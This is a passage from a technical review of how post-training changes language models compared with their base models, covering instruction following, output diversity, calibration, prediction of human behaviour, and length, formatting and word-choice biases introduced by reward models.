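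URIAL did less well on a wider range of models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from the original study, matched their official post-trained versions. Base models with URIAL scored much worse than the post-trained models on the second turn, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. The tests also showed that a base model can follow instructions to some extent without the prompt if the decoding settings are right.

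Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, looked for the least training that would have this effect. They used Llama-2-7B and an OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. For comparison, they trained each base model by SFT on LIMA, a set of 1,030 prompts and replies. An automatic judge then compared every other version with that SFT model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The base models without further training won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

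One experiment deleted the instructions and trained on the replies alone. The win rates still rose to 43.3% for Llama 2 and 43.7% for OLMo. A further test suggests this worked because the base model can already match replies to instructions. Given an instruction, the base Llama 2 model gave the correct reply a higher probability than a reply taken from a different instruction 80.4% of the time, about as often as the SFT model did (77.4%). But the base model gives even more probability to text that isn't a reply at all.

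Training on a single kind of task also worked. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons when trained only on 571 poems, and 23.7% when trained only on mathematics word problems. These models kept to the training format mainly on prompts that resembled the training data, and otherwise wrote fairly ordinary replies, though the mathematics model tended to end them with the four hash signs and a number that mark an answer in GSM8K. A Llama 2 model trained on chess game records was the exception, winning only 2.1% of comparisons and answering almost everything with more chess moves.

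Hewitt and colleagues also object to reading too much into a small number of changed tokens. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, they note, and yet finding the other 5% could be very hard. To find out whether the change is simple as well as sparse, they wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model:

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) exp(s(w))

Here s(w) is the sum of the rules' scores for token w. This has the same form as the distribution that maximizes reward with a KL penalty, applied to one token at a time. A blog post by Hewitt, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, gives the weights.

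- The score of the token that ends a reply rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. By then its odds are about 3.3 million times what they were.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score everywhere. The opening angle bracket, which is part of the chat template, gets −4, which divides its odds by about 55. Words that often begin an unnecessary refusal, such as "I" and "should", also become less likely.
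- Any token that has already appeared in the reply gets −1.5, which divides its odds by about 4.5.

With these rules and no training, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons against a model trained on about a thousand examples. Removing the ending rule reduced that to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule to 14.3%, and removing the fixed scores to 16.3%. Even 24.4% is a low win rate, and the paper describes only one of its three sample replies as really good. The result still shows that a simple change can produce basic instruction following, but not that post-training makes the same change.

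### The superficial alignment hypothesis

All this work bears on the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 when they introduced LIMA. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was a 65B model that did well after SFT on about 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, so it could be true even of a model whose output distribution is very far from its base model's. Choosing one format out of hundreds is a large change in probability even if it adds no knowledge.

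In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether post-trained models write anything that their base models cannot. They prompted the 7B base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to imitate the post-trained versions on open-ended questions, and measured similarity as the share of distinct word stems shared by two answers. With the best prompts, the imitations of Llama 2 Chat scored 0.33 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other. Two answers by Llama 2 Chat itself scored 0.34 and 0.36 on average.

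The two scores are close, but the test favored the base model. Its score is the best of five samples, while the chat model's is an average over pairs of samples. The best prompts also contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate. Lake and colleagues therefore show that a base model can write such an answer when told roughly what to put in it. They did not test whether it would choose that content unaided, and the experiment did not cover mathematics or code.

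The hypothesis does worst on mathematics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that performance on each task improved as a power law in the number of examples, much as it does in pretraining. A handful of examples was enough for the models to learn the style, but their scores on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions kept rising with more data. Post-training also made the models better at using new knowledge. If post-training only selected a format, the gains should have stopped once the models had learned it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar division in OLMo-2-1B, where minimal SFT taught the model the required structure and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

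Defenders can reply that the ability was already there and that more training made it easier to reach. The dispute is hard to settle without exact definitions of "knowledge" and "format". *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that the answer may differ between parts of a model. Post-training left the internal representation of a text largely intact, but in Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think it reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer. In those two models, the hypothesis held for the representation of the text but not for the model as a whole.

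Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program's length includes any prompt, LoRA update or training examples it contains, but not the model's weights or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. URIAL's prompt and LIMA's thousand examples are both attempts to find a short program, so they can be compared by length.

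They estimated these program lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models. Some programs reached strong performance with only 151 kilobytes. But getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened the program by several orders of magnitude. On this account, the base model makes high scores possible, and post-training supplies much of the information needed to reach them. The estimates are upper limits because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, so a much shorter program may exist that gets the same scores from a base model.

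## Sampling many answers: variety and resemblance to people

Because base rank can miss a loss of variety, researchers also give a model the same prompt many times and measure how much its answers differ. Measured this way, post-training makes the answers much less varied, and discarding bad answers explains only part of the drop.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with the branching factor. For a prompt x and replies Y of N tokens, it is

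B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

where H(Y | x) is the entropy of the whole reply in nats. Suppose a model writes three-token replies. It picks the first token from four equally likely options and the second from two, and the third is then certain. That makes 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 equally likely replies, so the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and B = exp(2.08/3) = 2. A tree that split two ways at each of three steps would also have eight endpoints.

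Nobody can list every possible long reply, so Yang and colleagues estimated the entropy from 50 sampled replies per prompt. They compared base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on five tasks: MMLU questions, writing under constraints such as banned words, news writing, story writing, and continuing strings of random characters. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and with a cutoff of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. The cutoff makes every model look somewhat less varied than it is.

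Post-training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and as much as tenfold at the start of a reply, from about 12 to about 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives roughly 249,000 possible continuations, compared with about 2.5 for a branching factor of 1.2.

The gap depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens both models' distributions, the branching factor on science and mathematics questions was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its post-trained version. The base model's accuracy still varied more between samples, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points, compared with 16.4 for the post-trained version.

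The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, in both base and post-trained models, even after a prompt of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of a model's reply with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A study that compares short base-model replies with long assistant replies will therefore mix the effect of length with the effect of post-training, unless it compares them at the same position in the reply.

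A base model can reach a low branching factor without any further training. Yang and colleagues used Fei and colleagues' nudging method, in which a small post-trained model supplies words where the base model is uncertain. They nudged Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the small model's words came early, and the branching factor soon dropped to levels typical of post-trained models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains these predictable paths and that an assistant-style opening such as "Sure" leads into them. If so, post-training may mostly change how a reply begins. The test is suggestive, but some of the drop may come from the small model replacing the base model's uncertain choices rather than from any effect on later tokens.

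The training stage that narrows output the most varies between models. On story writing, SFT cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate open pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that kept collecting preferences on the model's latest replies preserved more variety.

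### Random numbers and games

Ideally, a model asked for a random number would be equally likely to give any number in the requested set. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 15 such requests, including a die roll, a digit from 0 to 9 and a prime number under 50. They tested each model at four stages: the base model, after SFT, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning. Each reply began with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and the researchers collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

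The base models' preferences depended heavily on the opening of the reply. A model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, a model gave nearly the same distribution whatever the opening, and this distribution closely matched one the base model had produced after a particular opening. SFT seems to have extended one of the base model's many distributions to every opening. On these tasks, rewording the opening will not bring back the base model's variety.

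The later stages mostly concentrated probability on the peaks of that distribution. To measure this, Samanta and colleagues took the most likely answers that together made up 90% of the matching base distribution and added up the probability that each later model gave them. By the end of training, the total was about 1.43 times its starting level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

Samanta and colleagues chose the closest of 100 candidates after seeing the SFT results, which guarantees some of the match between the SFT and base distributions. In a better test across two model families, a distribution from one family's base model predicted where the other family's SFT model would settle. The researchers call the two training pipelines independent, but the Allen Institute built both, and people's shared preference for certain numbers would also produce some overlap.

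The pattern did not hold for integers from 1 to 500, where the later models put less probability on the peaks. With 500 options, 2,000 samples give an average of four per number, and the distance measure ignores that 250 is closer to 251 than to 3. For open-ended requests, such as a random colour or a one-word metaphor about time, Samanta and colleagues could not find a matching base distribution using the 100 openings. They used the average SFT distribution instead and found that DPO and reinforcement learning still concentrated it. It is therefore unclear whether SFT had selected something the base model already did.

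West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, at 8B and 70B. They asked each model for an integer from 0 to 10. Even the base models answered 7 most often, but the post-trained models favoured it much more strongly, and their answers diverged from a uniform distribution roughly ten times as much or more. The SFT version diverged least of the four.

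When asked for ten numbers in one reply, the three 70B Tülu versions used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeats. In random sequences of ten draws from 11 numbers, three repeats is the most common count, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Three was also the most common count for the base models, while every post-trained model most often produced no repeats.

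A predictable player does badly in games where an opponent can exploit that predictability. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that could see their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| 70B player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
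|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model is well short of random play, so it is a better randomizer than its descendants without being a good one.

### Stories, and whether the lost variety was worth having

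In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers used the average entropy of the labels to measure variety of content. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among post-trained models. Prompting for several stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

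This is probably because larger models fit the post-training data more closely. In their own training runs, Springer and colleagues found that models with a lower loss on post-training data wrote less varied stories, and that adding more SFT examples reduced variety further. They then trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, more varied data produced more varied output, as the SFT objective predicts.

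They also found a way to prevent most of the loss. During pretraining, they put short notes in front of each passage, describing features such as its topic and setting. During SFT, they kept the notes but excluded them from the loss, so that training changed how the model wrote about a subject but had little effect on which subject it chose. A 2.5B base model scored 8.56 for story entropy. Ordinary SFT lowered this to 6.88, whereas SFT with the notes gave 8.30, and average scores on standard benchmarks were nearly identical. The method has to start in pretraining, so it is not much use for repairing an already post-trained model. At 1B, adding notes only during SFT gave 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT.

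All these measures count a bad answer as variety. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that many base-model stories are poor or off topic, and an off-topic story raises the entropy as much as an inventive one. Lake and colleagues argue that for ordinary questions, losing most of this variety does no harm. On a set of controversial questions, GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the base Llama 2 7B's answers at 2.21 out of 5, against 4.78 for the chat version. On average, the base model's answers shared 17% of their distinct word stems with one another, against 36% for the chat model.

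Lake and colleagues found that the material missing from the chat model's answers but present in the base model's came mostly from unhelpful answers. The chat model's replies were much longer (412 words on average, against 37), and a single reply often covered points scattered over several base-model samples. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model tended to present both sides.

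In other words, some of the variety that used to appear across separate answers now appears within each one. This is a good argument for a user who wants one useful reply, but it is weak in the other cases, since 7 is no better than 4 as a random number, and a balanced essay is a poor substitute for a population in which some people say yes and others say no. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) also reports that post-training reduces the diversity of concepts that models express.

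Not everything that post-training removed was of poor quality. Springer and colleagues' method produced more varied stories than ordinary SFT at the same level of judged quality. West and Potts ran small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems per model on each. People judged a base-model poem the most original in every contest, the overall favourite in one, and the most pleasant in none. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference training on judgments like these would push a model towards pleasant poems, even if the judges could recognize the original ones.

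### Predicting what people do

Li, Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that post-trained models predict ordinary documents less well than their base models do. They suggested that RLHF models keep long replies coherent by building them around stretches of text that recur from sample to sample. Post-trained models are also worse than their base models at predicting people's behaviour.

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. A language model is given the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far, and assigns a probability p to the participant's next response. Its score is the average of −ln p over all responses, so lower is better.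 The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 21% for the participant's actual response.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues compared the post-trained model with its base model using Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores. Positive values mean that post-training made predictions worse. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model predicted better in almost every comparison.

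The gap has grown in newer instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. This trend comes from a single developer's models.

Lower randomness could explain why post-trained models predict human choices worse, because those choices are noisy and an overconfident model scores badly on them. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A and B those probabilities scores 0.61. If post-training sharpens them to 0.95 and 0.05, the score worsens to 0.93. But A is still the model's top choice, so the model still predicts 70% of people's responses correctly. Sharpening alone would therefore not lower accuracy. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on the experiments with discrete choices, so post-training must also have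 changed which responses the models give the highest probability. The result does not show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

The format of the prompt does not explain the gap either. The main results use no chat template, and adding one made the post-trained models worse. Including the participant's age, nationality and other details in the prompt had little effect on any model (between −0.02 and 0.02). The gap was widest in language and reasoning experiments. Binz and colleagues think reasoning training may overwrite the shortcuts and biases that base models pick up from human text.

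Further training can also make a model resemble people more. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on part of this data, predicted people better on experiments it had not trained on, with an average effect of 0.28. The damage seems to come from what developers currently train for rather than from post-training itself.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

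ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. A model that is always 80% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.20.

In the best-known early result, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was noticeably worse. The two models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration did not reflect a loss of knowledge.

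Newer models mostly show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU and separated the effect of training from that of the chat template. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options for each question.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
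|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Without the template, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The template raised ECE by another 0.027. Part of this error comes from the models' overconfidence in their own answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's, the models' confidence in it rose by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked.

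Multiple-choice questions are an easy case because one token contains the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, even small base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated.

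Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7, on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. SFT uses the same loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not, so their objectives don't correct the error. If this explanation is right, step-by-step reasoning should also upset calibration, because the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Even base models showed this effect on GSM8K, where their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

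In contrast, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions at every size tested, with three different measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, so the choice of model family cannot explain the disagreement, but the method of measuring confidence may. In their tests, the Qwen3 4B base model had an ECE of 0.04 when they used the answer probabilities and 0.45 when they asked the model for a percentage. Most of the evidence still suggests that base models are better calibrated, but a calibration result is hard to interpret without knowing how confidence was measured.

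Calibration is fairly easy to restore when a base model is available. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) rescales a post-trained model's confidence to match a base model's, without needing any correct answers. This cut the expected calibration error of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. GPT-4o's error fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the guide, so the method can work with a base model other than the one the post-trained model came from. The rescaling adjusts a single temperature, which cannot change the order in which the model ranks its answers. A model can therefore become well calibrated again while its output distribution remains far from its base model's.

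## Length, layout and word choice

Assistants' replies tend to be long, break into lists with bold labels, and use certain words far more than people do. A model may have picked up each habit in pretraining, from the example replies in SFT, or from a reward that favours it. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't separate these causes, so the most useful experiments change one stage of training and hold the rest fixed.

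### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF makes replies longer in part because much of what the reward models had learned was to score long replies higher. Researchers had noticed the increase in length early on, but mostly attributed it to a quirk of PPO. The experiments started with Llama 7B models that had already been through SFT. Training them with PPO on general questions, technical questions and dialogue made replies longer in all three settings.

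To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, *A Long Way to Go* sorted replies into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. Improvement at a given length made up only 2% of the total gain on the general questions, 27% on dialogue, and 53% on the technical questions, where the SFT model's replies were already close to the length limit.

They then threw out the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

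R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the task. The reward is 1 when a reply is L tokens long and falls as the reply gets longer or shorter than that. The table gives mean length in tokens, with the win rate against the SFT model in brackets.

| Task | SFT model | Standard PPO | PPO rewarding only length | Longest of eight SFT replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
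| General questions | 100 | 230 (58%) | 118 (56%) | 141 (48%) |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 (58%) | 252 (59%) | 249 (57%) |
| Dialogue | 59 | 94 (63%) | 98 (64%) | 117 (52%) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may favour long replies, but that can't explain the whole result. On general questions, the model trained for length won more often than the longest of eight SFT replies, even though its replies were shorter. On two of the three tasks, removing the KL penalty made its replies longer but its results worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the model must reach the target length by being more descriptive. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the reward models of 2023 than it is that the judges responded only to length.

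Attempts to remove the effect reduced performance. Tripling the KL coefficient cut replies to general questions from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. Balancing the preference data for length lowered the correlation between reward and length on the same task from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

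Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steadily with length among short replies, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. A fixed penalty per token, a common remedy for length bias, must therefore correct too much at some lengths and too little at others. They instead trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Overall accuracy fell slightly, which they attribute to the loss of a shortcut. People had preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model could reach that accuracy just by counting tokens.

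The problem has survived into recent models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on chat prompts, using a modern reward model. They compared the ordinary reward R with a rescaled one:

R′ = R / (1 + 0.33 ℓ/ℓ̄)

ℓ is the length of a reply and ℓ̄ is the average length of the replies sampled for the same prompt. A reply of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%, so a long reply can still score higher if it is clearly better. Because the length factor multiplies the reward, a reply with zero reward gains nothing by being short. It can gain if a length penalty is added to the reward instead, and in the researchers' tests, models trained with an added penalty rapidly shortened their replies and got worse.

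| Model | Further training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

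The extra thousand tokens did not improve scores on these two benchmarks of chat quality. Because both runs used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, the difference in length is strong evidence that the reward caused the growth. But Qwen3-8B was already post-trained, so the rescaled reward kept its replies from getting longer but did not return them to the length of a base model's replies.

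RLVR has less consistent effects on length. Li and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics problems. Standard GRPO lengthened its solutions to one set of problems from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 without raising its accuracy of 92.1%, but shortened its solutions to the harder AIME 2024 problems from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. Training with the rescaled reward cut solutions to the first set to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%.

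### Layout

Assistants format their replies in Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that software displays as bold text, headings and lists. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced all the words in models' outputs with a placeholder, kept the Markdown, and trained a classifier to identify which of four models had produced each text. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time for the post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral and 38.5% of the time for their base versions, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was probably lower for the base models because they mostly write plain text, but some of the gap comes from the task, since the post-trained models were answering chat prompts while the base models were continuing web pages.

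Preference data is one likely source of the habit. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built 200 pairs of replies for each feature they tested, such as bold text. The replies in each pair differed only in that feature, so an unbiased judge would prefer the version with it about half the time.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
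| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Zephyr shows that a preference for bold text is avoidable. Its training data came from GPT-4, but GPT-4 had scored each reply separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions instead of picking a favourite. People's preferences were similar to GPT-4's but milder. The replies they voted for had more bold text and lists, but not more emoji or links. People may not have preferred the layout itself, because better replies may also tend to have more formatting.

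A small amount of biased data is enough to make a reward model favor lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred reply differed only in having a list. A reward model trained without the added pairs preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% (at most about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

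They then used these reward models to choose training pairs for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used plenty of bold text and lists. After DPO it used more of both, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither, so filtering the preference data is not enough to prevent the increase. That reward model was itself trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and may have inherited some of its bias toward this formatting.

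Public leaderboards have the same problem, because a model can climb them by formatting its answers well. On Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running the site, added style to that calculation. In outline, the odds that model A beats model B become

ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + Σ γ_k d_k

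where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, d_k is the difference between the two replies in style feature k, and γ_k is the weight of that feature in users' votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Fitting everything together gives an estimate of strength with style held equal.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of headings (0.029). The coefficients for lists and bold text were smaller still, and the one for emoji was close to zero (−0.004). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that corrects for length, Markdown and loading time.

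These corrections are useful but imperfect. If users vote for long answers because long answers tell them more, the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. The corrections also don't change the models themselves. Asking for plain text is usually enough to remove the formatting from a reply, and post-trained models complied when Sun and colleagues told them to use it.

### Word choice

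The best-known example is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024) found in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They found 21 such words that had spiked in the abstracts for no obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did.

Pretraining is an unlikely source of the excess. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output. No regional variety of English stood out for using them, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian raters. Juzek and Ward also measured the entropy of Llama 2 7B on abstracts written by people and on GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The base model's entropy was almost the same on both (1.62 and 1.63), but the chat version's was lower on the rewrites (0.89) than on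 the originals (1.05). Post-training had made the chat model more certain on text in this style, though the test doesn't show whether the particular words were responsible.

They made a more direct comparison in Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Llama 3.2 3B and its post-trained version each continued 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, given the first half. Some rates per million words were:

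| Word | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. So the base model was much closer to human usage, at least for these words. The exact percentages are less reliable. The reported increase for "nuanced" was over 8,000%, but a rate of 0.6 per million means that the word appeared about once in the base model's text, and one more occurrence would have halved the increase. "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the post-trained model stayed on topic.

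The comparison does not show which stage of post-training was responsible. Juzek and Ward suspected preference training, so they tested whether people like these words. They had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, scored each version by how many of the words it contained, and chose 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited raters from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Across 4,039 ratings, the raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant effect.

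Even a preference that small can make a habit noticeable. In the usual model of choice between two replies, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, reinforcement learning carried to its optimum would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about seven, which is much less than the 80-fold rise in "nuanced".

The evidence from raters was weaker in the 2024 study. In it, 201 people in India chose between abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written with and without the 21 words. Overall, they slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The study had only 607 relevant ratings, and its prompts forced the words into the text whether or not they fitted.

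The later experiment avoided both problems, but it excluded any abstract containing the 21 best-known words, so it provides no direct evidence about "delve". Its raters were also less likely to choose the higher-scoring version when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase (46.6% of the time, versus 54.5% otherwise). If people have learned to recognize these words as signs of AI, experiments run today can't show what raters liked when the models were in training. The study also covers only one model family and English text.

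Developers can inspect the reward they used in training, while outsiders have to guess at it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as other users. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured replies that mentioned the creatures over replies to the same task that didn't.

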